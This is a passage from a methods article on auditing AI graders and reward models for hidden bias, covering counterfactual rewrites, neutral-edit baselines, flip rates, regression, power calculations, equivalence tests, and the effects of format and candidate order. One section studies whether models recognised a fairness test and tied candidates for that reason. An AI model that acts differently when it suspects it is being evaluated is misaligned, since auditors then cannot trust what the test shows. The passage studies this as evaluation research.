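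The second rewrite also helps check the rewriter. It has the same attribute value as the original, so the two should earn similar rewards if the rewriter changed nothing else that mattered. When the researchers rewrote a collection of chatbot answers for sentiment, the rewards shifted noticeably between the originals and the second rewrites.

### How well RATE works

In one experiment, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, assuming that making a film review longer shouldn't make it more positive. They began with 2,287 reviews in each of four groups: long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative. They changed the mix in steps until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. Simply comparing long reviews with short ones gave a large and growing estimate of length's effect, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

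They repeated the experiment with a real reward model and 5,148 answers rated for helpfulness and complexity. As the more helpful answers in the mix became more complex, the simple comparison showed a growing effect of helpfulness. The estimates from single rewrites and from RATE both stayed nearly constant, though RATE's were steadier. This result is therefore stronger evidence for rewriting in general than for rewriting twice.

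On a set of answers to everyday questions, however, adding the second rewrite substantially changed the estimated effect of length. Nobody knows the true effect, so the difference shows only that the choice of method matters. The better argument for RATE is that a single rewrite gives a wrong estimate whenever the rewriter consistently makes an unintended change that the grader rewards, as in the vowel example.

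RATE also showed that simple comparisons had overstated how much an established reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, favoured length. A successor that the company NCSOFT designed to correct this and other biases no longer favoured length, but it penalised complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice, as the method requires, cost about $60. Other researchers have applied the method to jargon and list formatting.

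### Pairs that differ in quality

In all the pairs described so far, a grader with no preference for the attribute should score both versions about the same. A grader that gives every input the same score would pass every test, so an audit also needs control pairs that differ in real quality, such as a correct answer and the same answer with a serious error. These pairs show whether the grader responds to quality. To check whether the test can find a bias, auditors use planted preferences instead.

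*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents RAND Corporation software that makes both kinds of pair. It tests stability by changing a response's layout, paraphrasing it, lengthening or shortening it, or resubmitting it unchanged. It tests discrimination with a "label flip", which rewrites the response so that the correct verdict reverses while the topic and structure stay the same. The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the average percentage of expected results across the four graders. The graders judge whether a response is harmful in FORTRESS and HarmBench, and mark a student essay from 1 to 6 in PERSUADE.

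| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged duplicate | 83 | 68 | 38 |
| Layout (three tests) | 73–83 | 50–62 | 35–53 |
| Paraphrase | 58 | 72 | 60 |
| Longer version | 65 | 77 | 43 |
| Label flip | 50 | 63 | not tested |

On FORTRESS, the graders did well on duplicates and altered layouts but gave the right verdict on only half of the flipped responses. An audit that tested only repetition and layout would have made them look dependable.

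Dev and colleagues' table gives only weak support for their conclusion that changes of layout disrupt graders more than changes of wording. The FORTRESS results show the opposite, and on the essays the graders did about as badly with unchanged duplicates as with altered layouts. The stability results are also hard to interpret because the scoring mostly counts agreement with an expected verdict. A grader that is consistently wrong can therefore look unstable. Comparing each grader's own scores on the two versions would avoid this. The samples were also small, with about ten items per test for each grader, so a result of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

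Some edits should improve the work and others should make it worse, because a lenient grader will spot improvements and miss faults. Dev and colleagues also edited records of AI agents at work, making 16 break the grading rules and 16 comply with them. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet for this test, correctly judged 15 of the compliant records but only 11 of the violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 12 of the compliant records and 14 of the violations.

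Making a text worse can be harder to automate than making it better. Human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking records but only 2 of the compliant ones, mainly because the rewriting model's safety training interfered. Reber and colleagues had similar trouble getting models to make answers less helpful.

Someone also has to confirm that an edit meant to damage a paper actually does. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), human annotators checked 92 edits meant to undermine a paper's argument. They judged that 90.2% did undermine it and that 79.4% were minimal. An AI reviewer that ignores such an edit is therefore right to do so about one time in ten.

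Control pairs also help testers judge how large a bias is. If a grader takes half a point off an answer for a serious factual error and adds 0.4 points for a particular phrase, the phrase affects the score almost as much as the error does.

For yes-or-no decisions, the tester needs enough borderline items, because a small preference won't change the verdict on an application that is clearly strong or clearly weak. Morla and colleagues made borderline cases the largest group in their test, with 20 of 48 profiles. A practitioner in each field then checked whether the cases were as clear or as borderline as intended, and together they agreed with 40 of the 48 labels. The triage practitioner disputed several cases labelled as clear rejections, objecting that triage ranks patients by urgency and doesn't turn them away.

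## Separating a preference from sensitivity to any change of wording

When a score changes between the two versions of a pair, the target attribute is only one possible cause. Language models often change their output after any edit, even one that keeps the meaning. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosing patients, excluding questions where the patient's gender matters clinically. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 14.9% of the questions, and rewording a sentence while keeping the gender the same changed it on 14.1%.

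The second figure suggests that small edits change about as many answers as the gender swap did, regardless of what the edits say. Without that comparison, the first figure would look like evidence that the model treats men and women differently. The two figures differ by about seven questions out of 919, which is well within chance. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers less often, but the gender swap had slightly more effect on it than rewording did (7.4% against 6.0%, p = 0.04).

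Changing a patient's gender in a text requires changing words, and the new wording can itself affect a model's output. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference, because it combines the attribute with one way of expressing it. They therefore make a neutral edit to each item as well, and test whether editing the target attribute changes the output more than the neutral edit does. Their models answer questions instead of grading, but a grader's score can change for the same reasons.

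### Matching the neutral edit to the tested edit

Larger edits change more answers. Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B read descriptions of patients and decide whether each could manage at home. Rewording 5% of the tokens changed the decision in 6% of cases, and rewording 60% changed it in 14%. The effect of a tested edit would therefore look too small beside a much larger neutral edit and too large beside a much smaller one.

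Their solution is to match the amount of text changed:

1. Software counts the share of tokens that the target edit changes.
2. A language model (GPT-5.2) rewords the original, keeping the meaning and aiming to change the same share.
3. If the result misses the target by more than half a percentage point, the model gets feedback and tries again, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt comes close enough, the researchers keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

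In one description, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens. The matching neutral edit changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

For gender, 196 of 200 neutral edits matched the target edit within the half-point tolerance. But when the target edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the neutral edits matched it. All the others changed too little, which makes the target edit look more influential than it is.

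A simpler neutral edit adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." Yang and colleagues also tried this, and the choice of neutral edit changed the size of the measured effect. Adding colourful language to the descriptions caused 26 percentage points more flips on the manage-at-home question than adding the fixed sentence did, but only 17 points more than the matched rewording did.

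The neutral edit must also leave unchanged anything that should affect the answer. Rewording a medical description, for example, can shift the emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable, which may justify a different answer. Such edits inflate the baseline, so the test misses some real effects.

### What survived the comparison

Yang and colleagues used this method to re-analyse MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no questions about each. Its creators had reported that changes of gender and style affect models' medical decisions more than they affect human experts' decisions. Yang's team tested four edits (swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language) on two Llama models, using five measures of change. Of the resulting 120 tests, only five were significant after correction, all of them for colourful language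 on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

One check tested whether the method could find an effect at all by swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after neutral edits. A second check asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which shouldn't matter. The larger model showed no significant effect on any of the five measures, and the smaller one showed a barely significant effect on one (p = 0.046). Both checks are easy to pass, so they provide little evidence about how the method handles effects of moderate size.

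The null results for gender also don't rule out a preference for one gender, because none of the five measures records the direction of a change. Suppose a model is slightly more likely to send women to a clinic than men. Swapping the patients' genders would raise the chance of being sent for men rewritten as women and lower it for women rewritten as men. A measure of only the size of these changes could be no higher than after a neutral edit, even though every change favoured women.

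Yang and colleagues also re-analysed DiscrimEval, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023 and which asks models for yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. They compared 14 profiles with that of a 60-year-old white man across 70 scenarios. On Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. The other three racial or ethnic contrasts also favoured the minority profile, by 0.69 to 0.89. None of the 14 contrasts exceeded the neutral edits on any of the five measures, and the researchers concluded that the effect of demographics was statistically indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase.

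That conclusion holds for the size of the changes, but the paper reports their average direction only for the demographic edits, not for the neutral ones. If paraphrasing moves decisions up about as often as down, a consistent shift toward one group would still be a preference. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the groups alike.

### Measuring a changed score

A hypothetical audit helps compare the measures. A grader scores each of 200 contract bids from 1 to 10 twice, once under supplier name A and once under supplier name B. A bid needs 7 points to reach the next round. Four of the bids score as follows.

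| Bid | Score under A | Score under B | Paired difference | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | +2 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | −2 | yes |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | no |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | no |

The flip rate is two out of four, or 50%. It leaves out the score changes in bids 3 and 4, which didn't cross the pass mark, and it counts the flips in bids 1 and 2 equally, although they go in opposite directions. McNemar's test, described earlier, accounts for direction but still uses only the flips.

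The mean absolute change averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their signs, which gives (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5 points. It uses every bid but can't show which name did better. Because it is never negative, it stays above zero for any grader whose scores vary at random.

The signed mean difference is the average effect defined earlier, which here is (2 − 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = +0.5 points in favour of A. Random ups and downs tend to cancel in this average, leaving the preference. Real effects can cancel too, so a grader that favours A for software contracts and B for building work could have an average of zero. The tester should therefore also look at the average for each kind of bid.

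*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used flip rates and mean absolute changes to test 18 models as graders of call-centre workers. The models read 3,000 real transcripts and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker greeted the customer. They also gave scores out of 100 for their own confidence and for the worker's strengths and areas for improvement. The researchers varied 13 attributes, including the worker's gender, past performance and politeness. Average flip rates ranged from 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model.

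Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also resubmitted unchanged transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict on 1.3% of these, compared with 5.4% of edited transcripts, so randomness explains only a small part of the higher rate. DeepSeek-R1 changed its verdict on 9.0% of unchanged transcripts and 10.9% of edited ones, so most of its flips could be random. The researchers take the gap between the two rates as evidence of unfairness. But resubmitting a transcript controls only for randomness, and the paper's main text describes no baseline of neutral edits to measure sensitivity to wording.

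One of the 13 attributes is close to a neutral edit. The researchers added a header with background details such as the time of the call or the weather. Changing these details moved the improvement score by 6.9 points on average, about twice as much as changing the worker's gender did (3.5 points). The comparison is rough because a header is a different kind of edit from a name or a pronoun. Still, if details like the weather can move a score more than gender does, the size of the gender effect is weak evidence of gender bias. These averages also don't show which gender was favored.

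### Measures that use probabilities

Some models report how probable each answer was, which lets a tester see changes too small to alter the verdict. Suppose the probability of a yes falls from 95% to 85%. The verdict stays the same, so the flip rate misses the change. The Jensen–Shannon divergence registers it. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the divergence is

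½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Here it is about 0.02. It would also be 0.02 if the probability had risen from 85% to 95%, so it doesn't record direction either.

Yang and colleagues found in simulations that this measure and the related Kullback–Leibler divergence detected effects far more reliably than flip rates did. Their simulated effect randomly pushed some answers toward yes and others toward no, so the result supports using these measures to detect sensitivity but doesn't show that they are the best way to find a preference for one side. Testers with only black-box access often can't get the probabilities these measures require.

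Regression can estimate both the size and the direction of an effect. Yang and colleagues applied it to 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each job. They asked two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, for each person's profession and recorded the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse". They then fitted

log-odds after the gender swap − log-odds after the neutral edit = β × d + error

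with d = +1 when the swap made the person female and −1 when it made the person male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models. Making someone female therefore multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6, and chance can't plausibly explain the result.

On Qwen3-32B, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the neutral edit. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was no longer significant, but β was. A tester who looked only at flips could have missed a bias that the regression easily detected, although that bias would seldom matter in such clear-cut cases.

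Swapping in both directions also helps if changing the gender words makes every biography a little clumsier. If clumsy text sounds less like a professor's, the log-odds will fall whichever way the gender changes. With equal numbers of swaps each way, that fall cancels out of β.

A test that always edits in the same direction lacks this protection. Yang and colleagues also repeated a study of pain treatment that used GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. Before correction for multiple tests, rewording the cases significantly shifted the model's average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons. Even a signed average therefore needs a neutral baseline, particularly when only one version has an added label or sentence.

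### A regression framework for graders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has developed a more general regression framework for graders. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, start from the fact that the steps on a scoring scale may be uneven. Moving from 5 to 6 may take a bigger improvement than moving from 9 to 10. Their model supposes that the grader's judgement lies on a continuous hidden scale, which cutpoints divide into the ten scores:

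φ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

P(score ≤ j) = 1/(1 + e^−(c_j − φ))

Here φ is the position on the hidden scale, c_j is the cutpoint between scores j and j + 1, and each x is a feature of the item or the grader. In the bid audit, x₁ could be +1 for supplier A and −1 for supplier B, so the full effect of the name would be 2β₁. Other terms could account for differences in bid strength or between graders.

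The same preference can then have different effects on different bids. Suppose half of the bids score 8 or more and about 5% score 10. Raising φ by 0.5 increases the share scoring 8 or more to 62% and the share scoring 10 to about 8%. An average of raw scores combines these effects, and it can also mislead near the ends of the scale.

The framework can separate noise from consistent differences between graders. In one example, the standard agreement statistic for a group of human and AI graders was below zero, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency, agreement rose substantially, because most of the disagreement had come from humans giving consistently higher scores. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how the analysis works but aren't evidence of how real graders behave.

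Regression can adjust only for recorded features. In another example, Dubois and colleagues include the difference in length between two answers and infer that the AI grader prefers longer ones irrespective of quality, but longer answers may also be better. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem, so the framework is most useful for analysing their scores.

### The bid audit in full

Across all 200 bids in the invented audit, the mean signed difference is 0.30 points in favour of supplier A, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√200 = 0.106, so the 95% interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.106, or 0.09 to 0.51. Taken as a single test, this is good evidence of a preference (p = 0.005).

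The tester also makes a neutral edit to each bid, such as replacing "our firm" with "our company". When the tester keeps the signs, the score changes average 0.30 points for the name swap and close to zero for the neutral edits. The mean absolute change, which ignores direction, is 1.2 points for the name swap and 1.1 for the neutral edits, so on that measure the supplier's name seems to matter little more than the choice between two synonyms.

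The mean absolute change could hardly have revealed this preference. If the paired differences follow a bell curve, removing the preference would lower it by only about 0.02 points. Most of the 1.2-point average comes from scores moving up and down for other reasons.

Now suppose this was one of 20 pairs of supplier names. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and p = 0.005 no longer passes. The corrected interval runs from −0.02 to 0.62, which includes zero.

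The tester could have planned for this. The number of bids needed to detect a given effect is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (standard deviation/effect)²

where z₁ depends on the significance threshold and z₂ on the power, the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. With one test, z₁ is 1.96 and n is about 197. With 20 tests, z₁ is 3.02 and n is about 375. With only 200 bids, the corrected test would detect a true preference of 0.30 points about 42% of the time.

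### Repeated sampling

Many graders give the same text different scores on different runs. Submitting each version several times and averaging the scores reduces this randomness. Suppose scores in the bid audit vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8. Randomness then contributes 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 to the variance of the paired differences, out of a total of 1.5² = 2.25. Averaging four runs of each version cuts the 1.28 to 0.32, and the standard deviation of the differences falls from 1.5 to about 1.14. If the mean difference stayed at 0.30, the result would pass the corrected threshold with the original 200 bids.

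These repeated runs would take 1,600 gradings, whereas grading both versions of 375 bids once takes 750. If the tester has more bids, using them is therefore more efficient than repeating runs, which can't reduce the variation between bids. Repeated runs also don't add bids to the sample, so treating the 800 pairs of scores as 800 separate bids would make the interval far too narrow.

Repeatedly sampling answers to unchanged text can't replace testing neutral edits. Yang and colleagues collected ten answers to each version in their medical dataset to measure the models' ordinary randomness. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than randomness would produce. Only two of those 14 also showed more change than the matched rewording on any measure. Part of the drop from 14 to two comes from the tests themselves, because the two comparisons use different statistics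 and the second is more demanding. Even so, a tester who had only resubmitted unchanged text would probably have blamed several edits for changes that any rewording could cause.

### Detection floors and planted preferences

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. The detection floor is the smallest effect the test would detect reliably, which usually means with 80% power. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates it as 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error. In the bid audit, the floor for a single test is 2.8 × 0.106, or about 0.30 points. With 20 tests, the multiplier rises to 3.86 and the floor to about 0.41 points. If the audit found no preference for the other 19 pairs of names, it could easily have missed preferences of 0.25 points.

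This formula assumes that the analysis works as intended. A planted preference checks that assumption. In the bid audit, the tester could plant one in the scores:

1. For each bid, randomly choose which of its two scores to label A. This removes any real preference but keeps the usual variation.
2. Choose 30% of the bids at random and add one point to their A scores, which plants an average preference of 0.3 points.
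3. Run the analysis and record whether it finds the preference.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and count the successes.

Running the test without the second step gives the rate of false alarms. Scores that are already 10 can't rise, so the planted preference may be smaller than intended, and the tester should check its actual size.

Planting a preference in the scores tests only the statistics. It wouldn't reveal, for example, that the software had failed to insert the supplier's name in half of the bids. To test the whole procedure, the tester can instruct the grader to favour a supplier and then run the audit from the beginning. The planted preference should be about as weak as the ones the audit is meant to detect. Arcuschin and colleagues told their grader to "always" approve or reject, and Yang and colleagues asked directly about the patient's gender. Both checks could catch a broken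 procedure, but neither shows that the audit would detect a preference of a few percentage points.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* found no significant demographic effects in 36 planned comparisons, but it also reports that its test reliably recovered only planted effects larger than those in dispute. When the models ranked candidates, the smallest effects the test could reliably detect were 0.132 positions for lending and 0.232 for medical triage, both larger than the penalty the audit was meant to rule out. The paper therefore claims to exclude such a penalty only in hiring.

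### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test can provide evidence that a preference is too small to matter. Before seeing the scores, the tester fixes a margin, such as ±0.25 points. Two one-sided tests then check whether the effect is below +0.25 and above −0.25. If both are significant at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. Checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin is equivalent.

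Suppose the difference between two other suppliers in the bid audit, C and D, averages 0.05 points with the same standard error of 0.106. The 90% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.22, which fits inside ±0.25, so the grader treats the two names as equivalent by that standard. With a margin of ±0.20, the same data would be inconclusive. In both cases, the difference would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

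*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, draws this distinction in its results. For one small model, it used 196 items to confirm that any effect of position was smaller than 4.5 percentage points. In a multiple-choice version with fewer items, the estimate was −7.8 points with a bound of 15.2, so the study reports the result as unresolved.

Equivalence tests can also check that edits are neutral. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three annotators compared the quality of the two texts in each of 250 pairs on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. The average ratings were all within 0.06 of 3, and the tests confirmed that they fell within a preset margin of 0.30.

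Very large samples create the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a negligible effect will be statistically significant, so it reports the narrowest margin the data support, roughly the size of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also calculates margins from the data, but warns that they exclude only larger effects. One of its comparisons, with 20 items and an estimate of 0.06 standard deviations, could exclude only effects of 0.26 or more. It did not establish whether an effect just below 0.26 would be harmless.

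Dubois and colleagues offer a conventional margin of ±0.1 standard deviations, or about ±0.18 on the log-odds scale, but the right margin depends on how the scores are used. If a tenth of a point often decides who wins a contract, a margin of 0.25 is too wide. For a reward model, the margin may have to be far smaller, because best-of-N selection can amplify even a tiny bonus. Few audits could collect enough pairs to rule out a preference that small.

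## How the form of the question changes the result

A tester can ask a grader to score each item on its own, accept or reject it, choose between two items, or rank several. The same preference gives a different result in each format. Suppose a deterministic grader rates bids on a hidden scale, the ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 10, and the grader adds 0.1 points to any bid from supplier A.

| What the tester asks for | Effect of supplier A's name |
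|---|---|
| A whole-number score | About one bid in 10 scores a point higher |
| Pass or fail | About one bid in 90 passes instead of failing |
| A ranking against three other bids | The bid rises one place in about one ranking in 30 |
| A choice between two identical bids | Supplier A wins every time |

Two audits of this grader could therefore report "one bid in 90" and "every time" for the same preference. The pass-or-fail question hides the most. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a grader may detect a change and still return the same verdict because the available verdicts are too coarse. Making the grader choose between otherwise identical bids shows the preference most clearly, but only if nothing else decides the choice. Real graders often favour whichever item comes first, or declare a tie if the instructions allow one.

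### Rating and ranking in FairFund-Bench

Published audits disagree about whether language models favour or penalise minority applicants, sometimes for the same models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) argued that differences in format could explain the disagreement. Lukk wrote 75 template appeals for help with medical, rent or education costs, and added names that signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated the priority of single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in each group.

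In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14), Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. A difference of 0.09 equals one extra point for about one appeal in eleven. In the rankings, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places below White claimants on average (0.017 to 0.116). Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 places below, with an interval that just included zero. Lukk found no effect for Black claimants in the rankings.

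The reversal therefore depends mainly on the Asian claimants, whose advantage in the ratings was barely significant (0.005 to 0.09). Black claimants, who had the clearest advantage in the ratings, lost it in the rankings but didn't fall behind.

Lukk also varied how obvious the test was. The appeals differed only in the names in a transparent group, while in a disguised group they also described different situations, such as a lost job or a broken-down car. Lukk rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with each situation and differences between situations canceled out in the average.

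When dividing money among transparent groups that varied race, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time, compared with only 2% of the time in disguised groups. The average gap between White claimants and the others rose from $36 in transparent groups to $121 in disguised ones. Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate models' disparities in more realistic conditions. Some of the increase may be noise, though, because the averages use absolute gaps and amounts vary far more when the appeals differ. Repeating the disguised test with four names from the same racial group would have shown how large a gap to expect by chance.

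Lukk's ranking instructions didn't mention ties, and the analysis excluded answers with ties as malformed. Some models did tie claimants, in 6.8% of the transparent groups that varied race and 0.06% of the disguised ones. Counting those ties as zero differences barely changed the estimate for Asian claimants, from 0.067 places to 0.065. But the instructions pushed models to put identical appeals in order, which a model with no preference can only do arbitrarily.

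Changing the criterion in the instructions made a larger difference. Models gave more money to people whose hardship had an outside cause than to people who had caused it themselves. The median gap was $165 when the criterion was only "funding priority", and $381 when it included a phrase about who was most deserving. An audit could therefore badly misestimate the size of an effect if its criterion is worded differently from the deployed grader's.

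### A test of the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in more closely regulated decisions. They took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage from Morla and colleagues' test and put Lukk's 40 names on them, so versions of a profile differed only in the name. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four with ties allowed.

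Before collecting data, the researchers chose one primary test, which was whether the effect of a Black-signalling name in hiring reverses between rating and ranking. The test did not detect a reversal. The effect differed between the formats by only 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval, from −0.15 to +0.17, is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so this result alone can't rule one out.

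The study had 36 planned comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's). None was significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results to 5%.

The ratings still suggest a small advantage for Black applicants. It was 0.047 points in hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 in lending (0.016 to 0.074), about half of what Lukk found for aid. In triage it was close to zero. When two models rated the hiring applications again with reasoning switched on, the advantage fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but this check was exploratory.

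The stronger evidence against a reversal comes from equivalence tests that used Lukk's published effects as the margins. For hiring, the ratings excluded an effect larger than 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. The original hiring rankings were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of 0.067 places. After seeing that result, the researchers collected 12,000 more ranked applications, and the combined data excluded a penalty larger than 0.052 places. They didn't collect more rankings for lending and triage, where the detection floors given earlier mean the tests could have missed a penalty of the published size.

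Even in hiring, the results rule out less than they first appear to. The bound of 0.052 places comes from comparing Black and White applicants, whereas the 0.067-place penalty in Lukk's rankings was for Asian claimants. The primary test has the same weakness, since Lukk's Black claimants showed no penalty in the rankings. For Asian applicants in hiring, the interval for the difference between the two formats ran from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations, so a small reversal remains possible for the group in which Lukk most clearly found one.

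Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities in the triage rankings and tried to recover them.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted disparities, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero, and those two are close in size to the disputed effect.

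When the researchers ran Lukk's original aid appeals on their five models, they found a 0.064-place penalty for Asian claimants in the rankings and a 0.193-point advantage for Black claimants in the ratings. Both effects were in the same direction as the published results, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something about aid appeals, or on pushing models to give a strict order, which the new hiring, lending and triage tests didn't do.

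The study's own check on wording also included a confounded comparison. After one rewording of the instructions, Black-signalling names appeared to lower hiring ratings by 0.32 points. But the assignment schedule had put those names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White-signalling names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points. Giving every name to every application, as in their main test, prevents this error.

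### Identical applications side by side

In some groups, Vohra and Ravikiran presented one application under four names that signalled different races, and the models ranked all four equally every time. The models also tied all the applications in a control condition, where the four names signalled the same race and gender and the applications differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. They never tied all four applications in the disguised groups, where the profiles differed in quality.

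Because of these ties, the transparent test can't distinguish a grader with no preference from one that would favour one applicant in an ordinary ranking but treats identical applications alike when it sees them together. Both return four equal ranks, so every paired difference is zero, and testing more groups would only add more zeros. All the ranking estimates in the study therefore come from the disguised groups.

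One explanation is that the models recognised the test and avoided showing a preference. To check, the researchers showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. Some requests contained a group of identical applications under names associated with different races. In open-ended answers, the models described 89% of these groups as tests of fairness or bias. But they said the same of 89% of the groups in which the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which tested nothing about race or gender.

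The study's results don't show whether the models tied candidates because they recognized a fairness test or because the applications were identical. When the applications were identical, the models usually called the request a fairness test and always tied the candidates. When the applications differed in quality, the models rarely called it a fairness test and never tied all the candidates. The instructions also allowed equal ranks for equal merit, so a tie may have been the correct answer. A tester could begin to separate the explanations by telling a grader that a disguised group of applications is a fairness test and checking whether the rankings change.

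The hobby groups also weaken an argument in *FairFund-Bench*. Lukk noted that models rarely split money equally between appeals that differed only in the cause of the person's need, and inferred that equal splitting is specific to traits such as race and gender. But unlike a hobby, the cause of someone's need can be a reason to give more or less. The ties between applicants with different hobbies suggest that models treat candidates alike whenever the only difference is irrelevant.

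Whether a model says it recognised a test also depends on the format of the question. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of five options, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised groups that varied race and 74% of those that didn't. When they answered freely, they described such a test for only 2% and 5%, respectively. The multiple-choice question therefore mostly measures how readily models pick that option when it is offered.

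Submitting the two versions in separate sessions avoids the problem of ties. In their free answers, the models also never described an application shown on its own as a fairness test. Separate sessions are therefore a sensible default, even for a grader that normally ranks. A second test can use disguised groups to match the format of actual use.

### The order of the candidates

The clearest effect in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings came from the order in which candidates were listed rather than their names. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average (0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in about one of every nine rankings. The gain was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so order mattered at least roughly as much as demographics, but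 not demonstrably more.

The researchers rotated the positions, so the gain from being listed first doesn't distort their demographic estimates. If a tester always listed supplier A first, that gain would look like a preference for supplier A.

Order can matter much more when a model chooses between two answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 such choices from models in four older open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the choice in 55.4% of cases.

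Random choices alone couldn't produce a reversal rate that high. Suppose a grader ignores order and picks answer A with probability p each time. The probability that it reverses its choice, by picking A then B or B then A, is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p = 0.5. A reversal rate reliably above 50% therefore means that order affects the choice.

The standard remedy is to submit every pair in both orders and average the results. This removes the bias from order, but a strong order effect still makes a preference harder to detect. Suppose a grader's log-odds of choosing supplier A over an equally good supplier B are 0.2, plus 2 when A comes first and minus 2 when A comes second. It chooses A 90% of the time in one order and 14% in the other, for an average of 52.1%. Without the order effect, it would choose A 55.0% of the time. The order effect means the tester needs about 2.4 times as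 many pairs to detect the preference with the same power.

### The numbers on the scale

The choice of scale can change scores even when the rubric keeps its meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the rubric's numbers, so that a high score meant poor quality, and compared the resulting disagreement with the disagreement from repeating the original question. The reversal affected all seven graders, to varying degrees. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that graders agreed with people most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. This supports using that scale for grading, but it doesn't show that the scale reduces hidden biases, because the people may share them.

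The ends of a scale can also create differences that don't exist in the grader's preferences. If a source label always raises a grader's underlying judgement by one point, but the grader can't give more than 10, the label will appear to have no effect on answers that would already score 10.

| | Score without the label | Underlying score with it | Reported score with it | Apparent gain |
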